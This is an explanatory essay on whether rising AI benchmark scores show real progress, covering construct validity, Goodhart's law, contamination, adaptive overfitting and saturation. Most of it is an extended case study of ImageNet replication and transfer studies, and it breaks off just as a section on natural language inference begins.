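# Does progress on an AI benchmark mean progress on the problem it was built to represent?

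## What a benchmark score is supposed to show

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. It stands in for a target problem, which people care about more than the test itself. For example, labelled photographs stand in for recognising objects, and medical exam questions stand in for giving sound medical advice. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to choose between methods, and policymakers have begun to consult them.

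Benchmarking took hold in the late 1980s. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had funded researchers who promised machine translation or computer vision within a few years and fell far short, and it needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how the agency set a narrow problem, published data for building systems, and scored every system on data withheld from the builders. Much of machine learning still works this way.

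A benchmark score may rise because systems have become better at the target problem, or because of features of the dataset, grader or leaderboard that the target problem does not share. The second explanation, dataset-specific exploitation, does not require cheating, and both can contribute to the same rise.

### From the problem to the claim

MNIST, for example, is an old and very simple benchmark made up of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A system must name the digit in each image. A postal service might want to know whether a system that does well on MNIST could read the postcodes on its letters.

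The target problem is reading the digits that people write on envelopes. The task is narrower, because each image holds one digit, already cut out and centred. A sorting machine also has to find the postcode, separate digits that touch, and recognise when a mark is a smudge, so a system could do the task perfectly and still fail in a sorting office. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from a loose concept, such as "reading handwriting", to a measuring instrument without first writing down what the concept includes.

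The items are a sample of all the digits anyone might write. If the collectors gathered them in a country where people write a seven without a crossbar, the score is weak evidence of performance on digits from countries where people add one.

A grader then decides which answers count as correct. For MNIST, the grader is a program that compares each answer with a stored label, so a system that reads a digit correctly is marked wrong if the label is wrong. Harder tasks need more elaborate graders, which make errors more often. OpenAI, for example, found tests in the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified that rejected working solutions. The score also depends on the harness, which is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, prompts and number of attempts. A system allowed three guesses per digit will score higher than the same system allowed one.

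A benchmark score reduces a system's results to a single number. The best accuracy on MNIST is about 99.87%, or 13 errors in 10,000 digits. Every error counts equally in that average. If most of the 13 are 1s that the system reads as 7s, a town whose postcodes contain many 1s will lose more mail than you would expect from the average.

The last link is the claim made about the system. Saying that it misread 13 images in 10,000 needs little defence. Saying that it can read postcodes is justified only if every earlier link holds, and saying that it reads handwriting as well as a person requires evidence about words and people that MNIST does not contain.

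### Construct validity

A benchmark score has construct validity to the degree that it supports claims about the target problem. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, list several forms that also apply to AI. A test has content validity when its items cover all the important parts of the target problem, so a digit test with no eights lacks it. It has predictive validity when its scores forecast later performance, such as next month's rate of missorted letters, and ecological validity when it resembles the setting where the system will be used. Convergent validity means that scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability. Discriminant validity means that they agree less with scores from tests of different abilities. If a digit test ranked systems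 exactly as a face recognition test did, one would suspect that the digit test measured image processing in general.

The last two forms are fairly easy to check, given enough models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks with saturated scores or formatting trouble and compared how the rest ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal of requests, benchmarks with the same answer format resembled each other more than benchmarks of the same concept did (regression weights of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept). Reasoning and knowledge could still be different abilities, because strong models tend to be strong at everything and the study did not remove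 that general factor before comparing benchmarks. But these rankings give little support for reading a higher "reasoning" score as a gain in reasoning specifically.

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers check such things. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models narrowed these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, cut the set to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each article, the reviewers then answered a list of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

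Of the 445 articles, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of the others a reader cannot tell a small lead from luck. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The appendix has a more telling count for the question here: 23 articles compared benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting, and 308 did not. (The reviewers classed most of the remainder as realistic already.)

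These figures describe what authors wrote, so an article in the 53.4% may still argue badly for its benchmark, and a benchmark outside that group may be sound. The coding also took judgement, and two reviewers who read the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The count excludes benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference, including some very influential ones.

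### When the score becomes the target

A test that is valid when it is released can lose validity as people work to do well on it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the shorter version now known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

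David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains briefly. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone and gets some tall players who play badly. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimising hard for the measure leads outside the range in which the correlation held. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that does not affect the goal, and adversarial Goodhart when someone games the measure on purpose.

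None of this means that a heavily used measure must be worthless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy between goal and measure, and work out what happens to $G$ as one selects for ever higher $M$. If both parts follow normal distributions centred on zero, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, then for a high threshold $m$

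$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \sim \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m .$$

With $a = 4$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, each extra point on the measure brings about 0.8 points of the goal, while the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the systems above the threshold shrinks towards zero. In this benign case, the measure can no longer be used to distinguish the top systems, but optimizing it still advances the goal. In the weak case, the goal stalls short of its maximum. In the strong case, it falls to its minimum. This happens in one example where the discrepancy has a heavy tail (extreme values are fairly common) and large discrepancies go with low values of the goal. Accuracy stops at 100%, so these limits do not apply literally to a benchmark, but they do show that we cannot predict what will happen to the goal from Goodhart's law alone, without knowing how the discrepancy behaves.

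A common problem in benchmarking is adaptive overfitting, which means fitting systems to one test set by repeatedly choosing whichever scores best on it. For example, if 100 digit-reading systems each have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors on a test of 1,000 images, the best of them will score a little above 92% by luck alone. If a team keeps that system, makes 100 variants of it and picks the best on the same test, the score can rise further even if the variants read digits no better.

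Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers search for exact copies and delete them, but reworded copies are much harder to find. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched part of the language model Olmo 3's public training data for items with the same substance as test questions. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in the harder CodeForces set. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches. Some of these matches are hardly leaks. One of those for MBPP is a function that flattens a nested list, an exercise that anyone who learns to program will meet.

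Their training experiment is harder to dismiss. They trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. Accuracy stayed flat on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 was close to guessing there. At the duplication rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. So a model can learn the style of a benchmark's questions as well as their answers, and testing it on new questions in the same style will not reveal this.

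A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated. Its index is $S = \exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the gap between the scores of the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap. The paper uses the square root of the number of items as the effective test size, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If the two models score 90% and 88% on a test of 10,000 items, the effective size is 100, the standard error is 4.4 points and the index is 0.82, which counts as high. With all 10,000 items, the standard error would be 0.44 points and the index would be practically zero.

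The count of 29 therefore depends a good deal on the choice of test size. When the team switched to full test sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although their order barely changed. The index also measures only how closely the top models' scores cluster, so a benchmark can rate as saturated even if they all score 30%. Saturation is not in itself a sign of failure, since MNIST, for example, is saturated largely because machines learned to read its digits.

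### Telling the two explanations apart

Five kinds of evidence can help distinguish whether a higher score comes from progress on the target problem or from exploiting features specific to the dataset. The two explanations predict different results for each kind of evidence, and each kind can mislead in its own way.

| Evidence | If systems improved at the target problem | If the gain is exploitation | What can mislead |
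|---|---|---|---|
| Replication test: a new test set built by the original procedure | Scores hold, apart from differences in difficulty | Scores fall, most of all for systems tuned longest on the old set | Flaws in the procedure recur in the new set |
| Altered-item test: questions changed in a controlled way, so that a system with the ability should still answer correctly | Answers stay correct | Accuracy drops, or the system repeats the answer to the original question | The change may make the question harder |
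| Partial-input test: information needed for the answer is hidden | Accuracy falls to the level of guessing | Accuracy stays well above guessing | A system may ignore the shortcut when it has the full question |
| Traces of contamination | Scores are no higher on questions found in the training data | Scores are higher on those questions | Reworded copies escape the search |
| Results on the target problem itself | They improve along with the score | They stay flat while the score rises | Other parts of the job may hold results back |

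For the digit reader, a replication test means collecting new digits from similar writers by the same method, and an altered-item test might thicken the strokes or tilt the images by a few degrees. A partial-input test could blank out everything but the margins of each image. A system that still named the digits would be using something other than their shape, perhaps differences in the paper they were written on. A replication test would not reveal that fault if the new digits came with the same differences in paper. The postal service could also use the fifth option and count the letters the system missorts when run on real mail, which gives the most direct evidence of the five but is usually the most expensive.

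A lower score on a new test does not by itself prove exploitation. Suppose the digit reader falls from 98% on the old images to 94% on new ones. Its errors have tripled, but perhaps the new writers have worse handwriting. One check is to give both sets to people, or to systems that nobody could have fitted to the old set. If they also lose about four points, harder images are enough to explain the fall. Another check is to compare systems of different ages. Adaptive overfitting builds up over years of tuning, so if it caused the fall, the newest systems should lose the most. If they lose less than the old ones, adaptive overfitting is a less likely explanation. Researchers used roughly this reasoning to attribute a fall in scores on re-created ImageNet photographs to the data. Neither check is conclusive, since contamination, for instance, could affect every system about equally. A new set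 that happens to be easier can also hide real exploitation by keeping the score steady.

### What has to be assumed

Even a score free of exploitation supports only some claims. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no finite dataset can stand for a general ability such as "language understanding". Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, but its rooms follow no system and a last door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that datasets are similarly limited to what particular people gathered from particular places, and that adding more data does not solve this. One of their examples is GLUE, a collection of English-language tests that its makers presented as a measure of general language understanding. The makers collected about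 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing. The resulting tests did not cover pragmatics (how context shapes meaning) or the proper handling of negation.

Opinion polls can support claims about large populations from finite samples because pollsters can say who belongs to the population. Similarly, the postal service could draw a random sample of the digits on this year's letters. But nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language, so nobody can say whether a set of questions represents it. The argument against generalizing from a finite sample is therefore strong for benchmarks of undefined general abilities and much weaker for narrow ones. Raji and colleagues similarly want benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks and other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for broader questions.

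Freiesleben and Zezulka formalize inference from benchmark scores as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$. The measured performance $M$ of a set of models $F$ supports an inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$, and bolder inferences generally require more assumptions. Even the most modest inference, that a system will make errors at the same rate on further data of the same kind, requires three assumptions: the system is independent of the test data, the test items are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Contamination and adaptive overfitting both violate the first assumption.

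Extending an MNIST result to digit reading in general also requires assuming that performance holds up on other collections of digits and under other reasonable scoring rules (external validity), and that the task, the items and the scoring fit what "reading digits" means (content validity). Recommending that someone buy the system requires assuming that the scoring reflects how serious different errors are in use, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call consequential validity. Sending a letter to the wrong city is worse than setting it aside for a human to read, but plain accuracy does not measure that difference.

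Interpreting a low score also requires assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 models were submitted to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out. The best result on any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. This shows that lives are unpredictable only if we assume that the data were adequate. The data covered only 4,242 families and left out things that mattered, such as one child's strong network of support outside her immediate family, so better data might have allowed better predictions.

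Freiesleben and Zezulka advise stating the intended inference, listing the conditions it depends on, gathering evidence for and against each condition, and then narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports. Often that is only a ranking, and Moritz Hardt, a machine-learning researcher, has argued that rankings of models carry over to new data better than the scores do. The postal service might have to replace "this system will misread 13 digits in 10,000" with "this system will probably misread fewer than the one we have now".

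## ImageNet and image recognition

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released in 2009. The name usually refers to the part used as a benchmark in a yearly competition from 2010 to 2017. A system must assign each photograph to one of 1,000 classes. The training set has about 1,000 images per class, and the public validation set has 50 per class, or 50,000 in all. Most papers both developed and tested models on the validation set, so in practice it has been the test set.

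The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, who use ImageNet as a case study, the organisers drew classes at random from more than 5,000, removed some obscure ones and later added 90 dog breeds so that systems would have to notice fine detail. They searched for pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr and elsewhere on the web. They then showed the results to people paid to do small online tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and kept the pictures that a convincing majority said showed the class.

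Each picture has a single label, although by one estimate about a fifth of them could reasonably have more than one. The competition therefore accepted an answer if the right label was among a system's five guesses (top-5 accuracy). Freiesleben and Zezulka show that this rule can give odd results. Given a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a system that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" is marked correct. One that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, a mailbox, a street sign and an Irish terrier is marked wrong, even if the dog is sitting in a street. Later research mostly reports top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, and the figures below are top-1 unless otherwise noted.

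ImageNet tests whether a model can sort pictures into 1,000 particular classes. That task has little practical use in itself, but it stood for image classification in general, and for some years researchers treated it as the measure of progress in computer vision. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network with eight layers, beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points and set off the wave of work now known as deep learning. The best top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

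According to statistical theory, a test set should stay unused until the final evaluation. Machine-learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet for anyone to use, as Moritz Hardt points out in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. For almost a decade, research groups chose between network designs by their scores on the same 50,000 ImageNet pictures, which risks adaptive overfitting. In the worst case, ImageNet scores could have kept rising for years after accuracy on photographs in general had stopped improving.

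### Building a second test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet validation set with new pictures and scored existing models on the new set.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" collected new pictures from Flickr using the documented search queries for each class. It considered only pictures uploaded at around the same time as the original ImageNet pictures, because cars and mobile phones look different ten years on. Mechanical Turk workers were given nearly the same task that was used to build ImageNet. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with a definition of the class and selected the ones that belonged. At least ten workers judged each picture. Every grid also contained some original ImageNet pictures, so the same people judged old and new together.

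Each picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. A low value usually means the picture is confusing or the label doubtful. For each class, the team estimated how selection frequencies were spread among the original pictures and drew ten new pictures with the same spread. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones would come from that range. Finally, the team checked the set by hand and removed wrong images, leaving 10,000 correctly labelled pictures.

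They did the same for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. Two of the researchers, both graduate students, labelled the new images, as students had for the original. Experiments on CIFAR-10 take little compute, so researchers have probably tuned models to it even more than to ImageNet.

Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The winner of the 2013 competition had scored 89%, so the drop was equal to about five years of progress.

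### Dividing up the gap

Recht and colleagues split the gap into three terms. Let $L$ be a model's error rate, $S$ the old test set and $S'$ the new one. Let $D$ be the whole population of pictures that the old procedure could have produced, and $D'$ the population that the new procedure could have produced. Written so that a loss of accuracy comes out positive,

$$L_{S'} - L_S = \underbrace{(L_D - L_S)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_D)}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{S'} - L_{D'})}_{\text{sampling}} .$$

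The adaptivity term is how much the model's score on the old test set is inflated because people tuned on it. The distribution term is the difference in difficulty between the populations from which the old and new test sets were drawn. The sampling term is the effect of chance in which images were drawn for the new set.

Chance is easy to rule out because, with 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way, and a 99.99% interval only two.

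The other two terms are harder to separate because nobody can measure $L_D$. If a single model loses 12 points, the whole drop could come from adaptive overfitting or from harder pictures. Comparing models of different ages can help, as with the digit reader, because adaptive overfitting should hurt the latest models most, while harder pictures should hurt old and new models alike.

The team therefore tested dozens of models, from before AlexNet up to the best of 2018. The results fell close to a straight line:

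$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2 .$$

For AlexNet, which scored 56.5% on the old set, the fitted line predicts 42.5% on the new one (1.11 × 56.5 − 20.2), and it scored 44.0%. For PNASNet, the best model on the old set at 82.9%, the line predicts 71.8%, and it scored 72.2%. AlexNet lost 12.5 points and PNASNet 10.7, so the model with more years of tuning behind it lost less. PNASNet led AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old set and 28.2 on the new one. If adaptive overfitting had produced half of the lead on the old set, the lead on the new set should have been closer to 13 points.

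The order of the models hardly changed either. PNASNet fell from first to third and a closely related model rose from fourth to first, but the two had originally been within half a point of each other. The slope was steeper on CIFAR-10, at 1.69, so the later models lost less accuracy there too.

Recht and colleagues interpret slopes above 1 as a sign that models become more robust as they become more accurate. I would hesitate to rely on that interpretation if the new pictures are simply harder, for reasons that follow from their own mathematics.

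In their model, each picture has a difficulty and each system a skill $s$. Difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a system's accuracy works out as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. That curve is steep in the middle and flat near the top, so the same gain in skill adds more points at 70% than at 80%. Suppose that the new pictures are harder by a fixed amount, just enough to take AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The same shift would take PNASNet from 82.9% to about 74%, close to the 72.2% it scored. Harder pictures alone would therefore make the line steeper than 1. The curve also fits better than the straight line at the bottom of the range. For the one method older than AlexNet, the line predicts 18.8%, and the method scored 24.1%.

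The experiment rules out overfitting that grows with time. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, it can't rule out overfitting that makes every model lose the same number of points. To test for that, someone would need a second sample from the original collection that had stayed hidden all along, and they knew of none.

Recht and colleagues offer two explanations for why so much reuse of the test set did so little damage, and don't choose between them. Researchers may mostly have built on results that clearly beat the previous best, which limits how much information about the test set leaks into their choices. Or the networks may be too similar for selection to find one that suits only these 50,000 pictures. The networks did make many of the same errors on CIFAR-10.

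### Harder pictures

If the distribution term explains the drop in scores, small changes in how people choose the pictures should change the scores a lot. Recht and colleagues tested this by drawing two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates. The matched set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, and models scored 11.8 points lower on it than on the original. The second set included only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, which raised the average to 0.85, and models scored 3.2 points lower than on the original. The third set used the ten most often selected pictures in each class. Its average was 0.93, and models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original. All three sets had correct labels, yet scores on the first and third differed by about 14 points, roughly the whole range of scores among the post-AlexNet networks they tested.

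This was puzzling because the matched set was supposed to have the same selection frequencies as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching had gone wrong. Ten workers' judgments give only a noisy measure of how clear a picture is. An ordinary Flickr picture that scores well probably did so partly by chance, whereas an ImageNet picture with the same score comes from a collection that people had already filtered for clarity.

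They compare this to matching a pile of coins rigged to always land heads with a pile of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads each time, those coins will have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

In a simplified version of their model, the matched set is a mixture of pictures as clear as ImageNet's and pictures as clear as Flickr's. The ImageNet-like pictures make up $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ of the set, where $n$ is the number of workers and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the spread of selection frequencies on Flickr. With ten workers and $\alpha = \beta = 2$, that share is 10/14, so nearly three pictures in ten would be no clearer than typical Flickr pictures.

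Engstrom and colleagues then measured the frequencies again, with 40 workers per picture. The original pictures averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set was less clear. After correcting for this, they estimated that 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained. The slope of the line fell to 1.01, give or take 0.09. Even at the low end of that margin, about 24 of the 26 points between AlexNet and PNASNet would carry over to new pictures. The correction depends on a statistical model of the workers' judgements, but a cruder method with fewer assumptions also cut the drop by more than half, to 4.6 points.

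The leftover 3.6 points could be adaptive overfitting or some other difference between the sets. Either way, most of the drop that first caused alarm came from the difficulty of copying a dataset. The models still compare poorly with people, though. In a small test on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old, including those the models most often got wrong.

### Errors in the labels

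Around 2020, researchers began examining ImageNet's labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* reported 2,916 wrong labels in the validation set, about 6% of it, but correcting them did not change the ranking of models. For *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels and allowed several per picture. Among the weaker half of their models, accuracy on the old and new labels rose together, along a line with a slope of 0.86. The link was weaker among the stronger models, several of which already agreed with the new labels better than ImageNet's original labels did. For these stronger models, a higher ImageNet score may partly reflect skill at guessing which labels the original annotators would have given. This is a mild form of dataset-specific exploitation, and a replication test that uses the same annotation procedure could easily miss it.

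### Transfer to other pictures from the web

A new test set with the same classes and images from the same website can't show whether the gains extend to other kinds of image. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8% on 12 other datasets, including food, birds, cars, aircraft, flowers, textures and scenes.

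They used each network in three ways. In the first, they froze the trained network and fitted a simple classifier to the outputs of its second-to-last layer. In the second, they fine-tuned the network, meaning they continued training all of it on the new dataset. In the third, they kept only the architecture (the network's layout) and trained it on the new dataset from scratch. They compared accuracies on a log-odds scale, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where going from 98% to 99% is a much larger change than going from 50% to 51%.

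The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99 with frozen networks and 0.96 with fine-tuning. For networks trained from scratch, it was only 0.55 overall, but it depended on the size of the dataset. It was 0.29, which is not statistically significant, on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 images, and 0.86 on the larger ones. Architectures that did better on ImageNet therefore tended to do better on other datasets too, given enough data to train them.

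Kornblith and colleagues got the 0.99 correlation after retraining all the networks with the same settings. When they used the versions that developers had published, the correlation for frozen networks was weak and not significant. They traced this to four training choices, such as label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less confident in each answer. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but on the other datasets they affected frozen networks about as much as swapping the best network for the worst. Some developers had therefore gained a little accuracy on ImageNet while making their frozen networks worse on other datasets, which the ImageNet score alone would not have shown. Fine-tuning removed most of the harm.

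### Six applied datasets

All 12 of those datasets came from the web, many through keyword searches on Flickr or Google, much as ImageNet did. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) pointed this out in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* and chose six datasets that people had collected for a practical purpose. Four came from competitions on Kaggle, a website where organisations post data and entrants compete to make the best predictions from it. The researchers fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to 2022 designs, on each dataset and searched widely for the best training settings.

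Across all 19 networks, higher ImageNet accuracy went with better results. But much of that trend came from the oldest and smallest networks. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, it nearly vanished:

| Dataset | Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Locate proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Name the animal in a picture from an automatic camera | 0.11 | 0.17 |
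| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Judge whether a skin lesion is cancerous | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diagnose a crop disease from a photograph | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| APTOS 2019 Blindness | Grade eye damage caused by diabetes | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The slope is how many points a network gains on the task, scored from 0 to 100, for each extra point on ImageNet. With a slope of 0.01, a network that scores ten points higher on ImageNet would score a tenth of a point higher on grading eye damage.

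A flat slope might mean only that accuracy on the task is already near its maximum, as it is on MNIST. This seems true of EuroSAT, where every network that scored above 60% on ImageNet classified at least 98.5% of the satellite images correctly.

For the eye disease, Kaggle's results rule that explanation out. The competition scored entries by quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with the clinicians' grades that penalizes large errors more than small ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Fang and colleagues submitted their own networks after using larger images, extra training data and more data augmentation (random changes to the colour and geometry of training images). ResNet-50 scored 0.896, and ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family with a higher ImageNet score, scored 0.890. The winning entry, which combined several networks, reached 0.936, so scores well above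 the plateau were possible.

One network in the winning entry, an Inception-ResNet v2, scored 0.927 by itself, so the winner's advantage did not come only from combining networks. Fang and colleagues had submitted the same basic architecture and scored 0.896. The winner's methods included a different training objective and a new final pooling layer (a late step that condenses what the network has extracted from the image), so the difference of 0.031 may be due to both training and a small design change. Fang and colleagues' own additions had also improved on their original networks by at least 0.03. None of these improvements came from a better ImageNet architecture.

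Fang and colleagues also checked other explanations for the flat slopes. Their datasets have between two and 28 classes, fewer than most of the earlier ones, but CIFAR-10 has only ten and still showed the usual strong correlation in their setup. Their training sets were about as large as those in the earlier study. Noise doesn't seem to explain the flat slopes either. On every dataset except EuroSAT, a network's average result on the other applied datasets helped to predict its score, even after accounting for its ImageNet accuracy. Some networks were better at this kind of work, and ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to which ones.

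They suspect that the source of the images makes the difference, because a network trained on web pictures will have seen something like any other web picture. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all six cases. Microscope images of proteins look nothing like ImageNet but have the steepest slope, and the cassava leaves are ordinary photographs but have almost none. The choice of metric also matters. For melanoma, plain accuracy followed ImageNet more closely than the competition's own measure did.

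The study also focuses on architecture, and image recognition has improved in other ways. Fang and colleagues tested CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on a very large and varied set of web images and captions. The largest CLIP model beat all the earlier networks. The experiments end in 2022, so they don't show how today's general-purpose models would do on the same six tasks.

### Rankings and scores

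In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Hardt concludes from the ImageNet years that model rankings replicate from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. He therefore considers rankings the main scientific product of a benchmark.

Several results support the first half. Besides the drop that Recht and colleagues found, standard ImageNet models lose 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet, a test set that shows objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt ImageNet by searching only the captions in LAION, a huge public collection of web images. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the rebuilt version. The pictures within each class were far more alike in the original, probably because people who choose pictures by eye favour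 stereotypical ones.

In *ImageNot* (2024; journal version 2026), Salaudeen and Hardt tested how different a dataset could be from ImageNet and still have led researchers to the same architectures. ImageNot matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but differs in nearly everything else. Its classes are unrelated nouns that ImageNet lacks. The images come from LAION, and a language model chose them by comparing each caption with the dictionary definition of the class. No person checked the labels, so many are wrong.

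Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known architectures from scratch on ImageNot. They fixed the same tuning budget for every network in advance, so that they wouldn't be tempted to keep adjusting a network until it reached the rank they hoped for.

The nine networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were much lower, from about 40% for AlexNet to about 60% for EfficientNet V2, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But the relative gains were nearly identical, with the best network about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. Across all nine, relative accuracies on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99 and followed a line with a slope of 1.01.

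This is strong evidence that the main advances of the ImageNet years were not specific to ImageNet. It is weaker evidence about ImageNet rankings in general, because Salaudeen and Hardt picked architectures that had changed the field, and took wide availability in software libraries as a sign of influence. An architecture that worked only on ImageNet would probably never have become popular enough to be included. They also picked only nine, and some of the leading networks are so close that their order on CIFAR-10 varied between training runs.

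Fang and colleagues' results set a firmer limit on how far rankings carry over. Above 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a network's rank there hardly predicts its rank on the eye-disease task. Comparing networks that are too similar doesn't explain this, since ImageNot preserved the order of the newer networks too. The two studies differ in where the images came from and in whether the networks were trained from scratch. Training from scratch probably doesn't explain why the rankings held on ImageNot, because on Kornblith and colleagues' 12 web datasets it produced a weaker correlation with ImageNet than fine-tuning did. Tuggener and colleagues found the same in a study of 500 architectures that included several datasets from outside the web. The source of the images is a likelier reason. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned networks in the same way on CIFAR-10 and on their applied datasets, and found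 the strong correlation only on CIFAR-10, although those datasets differ in other respects too.

In the 2026 version of their case study, Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with Hardt. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how accurate those models will be. They do not discuss Fang and colleagues, whose results call for a narrower conclusion. ImageNet rankings carry over well to other pictures from the web, and large early steps such as AlexNet's successors carried over more widely. A clinic choosing between two recent networks to screen for eye disease would learn very little from their ImageNet scores and would do better to test both on its own images.

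Hardt does not expect the stability of the ImageNet years to last. Researchers trained ImageNet networks on the same fixed set of pictures, but language models train on much of the internet, so one model may rank above another because it has seen far more material resembling the test. He suggests fine-tuning every model on the same practice material before the test. A second problem is that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest ones.

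## Textual inference and Winograd schemas

In the largest language-understanding benchmarks of the 2010s, the main fault was that people who followed the instructions for writing the questions left clues to the answers. A replication test like ImageNet's would probably have missed this, because new questions written under the same instructions would have contained the same kinds of clues.

The task in those benchmarks is natural language inference. A system receives two sentences, called the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" implies "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and leaves open whether the dogs are chasing a stick.

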